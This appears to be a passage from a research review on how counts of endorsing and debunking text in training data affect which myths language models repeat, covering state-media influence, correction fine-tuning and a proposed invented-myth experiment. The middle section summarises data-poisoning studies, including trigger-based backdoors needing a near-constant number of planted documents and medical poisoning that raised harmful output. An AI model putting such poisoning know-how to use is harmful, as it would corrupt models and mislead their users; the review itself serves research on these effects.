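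This splitting had a large effect on Krestnikov's results. Against only the wrong solution that appeared in training, the correct solution's share was 77.6% instead of 59.0%. It also had the higher average probability per token in 87.4% of pairs. In another experiment, he trained models with 3.5 million parameters on wrong solutions that followed one of several false rules, picked at random for each problem:

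| Number of false rules | Pairs in which the model preferred the correct solution | Correct solution's share against all the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

Adding a second false rule raised the pair score by 32 points without making the model any more likely to favour the truth. Such small models give some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training, and a longer list of possible errors includes more of these solutions, so the fall in the last column doesn't mean that more rules made the models worse.

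A popular myth, like a single false rule, usually has one wrong answer, so the probability isn't divided among several. But some myths have several common versions. If a test compares the truth with only one version, the model will look better informed about a myth with five common versions than about a myth with one. A researcher should add up the probabilities of all the common false versions, and do the same for different wordings of the truth.

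Krestnikov also varied the proportion of solutions that followed the false rule. At 60%, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80%, it did so in 90%. Splitting can't have inflated these scores, because each problem had only one false answer. The scores are good evidence that the ratio of false to true text affects what a model prefers. However, each added false solution replaced a true one, so the model may have responded to the ratio or only to the number of false solutions.

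Random errors influenced the model less than in proportion to their frequency. When the training data contained four different wrong solutions for every correct one, the model gave the correct solution 36.1% of the probability. It would have given it 20% if it had matched the frequencies in the data.

These models were small, and most of the text was mathematics. Krestnikov found the same contrast in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, where the correct solution's share against one false rule stayed between 49.3% and 50.7%. He also tested ordinary prose by replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in 46% to 49% of pairs. But little else in their training text conflicted with the altered version. With a real myth, text on related subjects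 could conflict with it and give the truth an advantage that these experiments don't test.

### From state media to chatbot answers

Waight, Yang and colleagues traced a set of texts from the corpus to the answers of commercial models in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They both counted the texts in the corpus and ran training experiments. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* compared a corpus with models' stances but did not change the training text.

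The researchers began with news articles that the Chinese government had scripted or promoted through an official app. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, about 3.1 million documents shared long word sequences with these articles. That is 1.64% of the Chinese documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so counting only documents from those sites would have missed most of them.

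The researchers then checked whether commercial models had trained on such text. They gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from CulturaX.

Waight and colleagues further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of CulturaX that excluded both. They then gave each model ordinary English post-training and compared its answers with those of the original model. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese more favourably to the Chinese government than the original did almost 80% of the time.

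Training on scripted news, other state-controlled news or a random sample made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. The scripted articles matched the other state-controlled news in topic and date, so their extra effect probably came from how they described events. After 64,000 documents, the model trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy and not an autocracy, while the model trained on the random sample still answered that it is an autocracy.

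The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, and a favourable tone isn't the same as a false belief. The main limitation for the hypotheses about myths is that the researchers varied the amount of favourable text without adding critical text, so we can't tell whether a thousand critical articles would have offset a thousand scripted ones.

Finally, the researchers asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. People who compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing the language of the question judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government where the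 media were less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

The comparison between countries is a correlation, and scripted news is only one possible cause. For example, censorship also removes criticism from the web, which would lower *D* without changing *E*. The training experiment shows that state media can change a model's answers, but it doesn't show how much of the pattern in commercial models is due to state media.

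Waight and colleagues expect this kind of influence to be strongest when the text is plentiful, consistently phrased, and in a language that is rare in the training data and spoken mainly in one country. Popular myths in English usually meet the first two conditions but not the third, and there is far more English text that could counteract them.

### Absolute number or share

A thousand endorsements of a misconception are a much smaller share of a trillion-token corpus than of a billion-token one. If that share determined their effect, researchers would have to divide every count by corpus size before comparing models.

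Studies of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the training data, suggest that the absolute number of planted documents can matter more than their share of the data. *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of documents for a large model as for a small one, even though the large model's corpus contains more clean text.

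This result doesn't transfer easily to myths. The attack teaches a model to respond to a trigger, a rare phrase that appears almost only in the planted documents, however large the corpus becomes. A larger web corpus will contain more endorsements of a myth, but also more debunkings and accurate text on the subject. The near-constant number of planted documents is therefore compatible with the stance-balance hypothesis.

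Medical claims are a closer comparison because they compete with a large amount of accurate text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced a very small share of a training corpus with false medical text. Clinicians who didn't know which model had written each passage found that the resulting models wrote harmful medical passages more often. So false text can increase harmful output even when it is a small share of the whole corpus and accurate text exists. But it may still be a large share of the text about one treatment, which is the share that the stance balance measures.

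### Training on corrections

Most of these experiments added falsehoods. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,611 claims about politics, health and science that fact-checkers had rejected, and paired each with a correction based on the fact-check. They fine-tuned four open models on a mixture of these pairs, which made up 5% of the examples, and 30,609 ordinary questions and answers.

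On average, the models' accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and they rejected 76.0% of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8%. The researchers also varied the share of corrections for one model, Mistral 7B:

| Share of corrections | TruthfulQA accuracy | New false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% |
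| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% |

The model in the first row had no additional training, so some of the jump between the first two rows may come from training on the ordinary questions rather than the corrections. The rise from 2% to 10% is better evidence that the corrections had an effect.

What the models learned is less clear. After training only on health claims, a model rejected 84.2% of new false claims about health, 61.8% of those about politics and 68.5% of those about science. It can't have learned about the political and scientific claims from the health corrections. It may have learned to recognise how misinformation sounds, as Raza and colleagues suggest, or simply to reject claims more often. The rejection rate for true claims would distinguish the two, but Raza and colleagues don't report it.

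These pairs also differ from debunkings in a pretraining corpus. In fine-tuning, developers usually train the model to produce only the response, so it learns to answer the false claim in the question with a correction. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the whole passage, including the sentence that states the myth.

This may be why training on documents that reject a claim can lead a model to adopt it. *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* reports that models adopted claims from training documents that labelled them false. A commenter on *Negation Neglect*, a post about models that fail to learn negations, points out that a text has to encode a claim in order to negate it. Training on the negation could therefore make the claim easier for the model to produce. If so, the effect of a debunking would depend on the form in which the model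 trains on it, and a fact-check in the corpus might not have the same effect as a correction in post-training.

### An experiment with nine combinations

None of these experiments varied endorsements and debunkings independently. An experiment that did could separate the four hypotheses much more clearly than a regression on real myths.

The myths should be invented, so that the corpus contains no other passages about them and the researcher knows *E* and *D* exactly. For example, a myth might be that an invented fish's stripes fade in moonlight, when they actually fade in cold water. An endorsement would state or assume that moonlight is the cause, and a debunking would mention that claim and reject it. In half of the training runs, cold water would be the myth and moonlight the true cause, so that the overall result doesn't depend on which cause sounds more likely.

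Each myth would have 0, 100 or 1,000 endorsements and 0, 100 or 1,000 debunkings. That gives nine combinations, with these stance balances:

| | *D* = 0 | *D* = 100 | *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E* = 0 | Undefined | −1 | −1 |
| *E* = 100 | +1 | 0 | −0.82 |
| *E* = 1,000 | +1 | +0.82 | 0 |

With ten myths for each combination, a single training run would cover 90 myths and need 66,000 passages. At 100 tokens each, the passages would make up less than 0.1% of a ten-billion-token corpus. The researcher could repeat the training nine times and move each myth to a different combination each time, so that every myth serves as its own control. Every run would contain the same number of added passages, so it would need no filler text.

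The passages should vary in wording and style so that the model can't just memorise one sentence. *Layer of Truth* (2025), which trained models further on false versions of known facts, wrote each statement in the style of social media, encyclopedias, news, forums and academic texts. Endorsements and debunkings should use the same mixture of styles, or the effect of a passage's style could be mistaken for the effect of its stance. Training the model from scratch with the passages scattered throughout the corpus would also be better than adding them at the end, where they might have an unusually strong effect.

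In the first version of the experiment, debunkings should reject the claim without giving the true cause, cold water. If they also mentioned cold water, they would strengthen the association between the fish and both the false and true answers, and a model that ignored negations might seem unaffected by debunkings. A second version could add the true cause and measure how much it helps.

The hypotheses predict different changes in the model's endorsement:

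| Change in the training text | Total mentions matter | Only endorsing mentions matter | The stance balance matters | The counts matter little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1,000 debunkings to a myth with no mentions | Rises | No change | Falls | Little change |
| Add 1,000 debunkings to a myth with 100 endorsements | Rises | No change | Falls | Little change |
| Raise both counts from 100 to 1,000 | Rises | Rises | No change | Little change |
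| Add 1,000 endorsements to a myth with 1,000 debunkings | Rises | Rises | Rises | Little change |

If a myth had 100 endorsements and no debunkings in the training data, a model that matched frequencies exactly would endorse it 100% of the time. Adding 1,000 debunkings would reduce this to 9%. Real results would be less extreme, and 100 passages may be too few for the model to learn a myth. The researcher should check this by comparing myths that have only the 100 endorsements with myths that have no mentions. If the model endorses both equally often, the experiment needs more passages per myth.

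The experiment would also estimate *w*, the weight of a debunking relative to an endorsement. With equal numbers of endorsements and debunkings, a model should endorse a myth with probability 1/(1 + *w*), so an endorsement rate of 60% would mean that *w* is about two thirds.

Experiments with invented myths exclude most of the other causes of repetition, so testing whether the counts matter little requires varying some of those causes too. The researcher could write some myths to sound plausible and others to sound far-fetched, and ask about them in several kinds of prompt. If plausibility changed the model's rate of endorsement by 40 percentage points and a tenfold increase in endorsements in the training data changed it by only five, the counts would have a real effect but would poorly predict which myths a model repeats.
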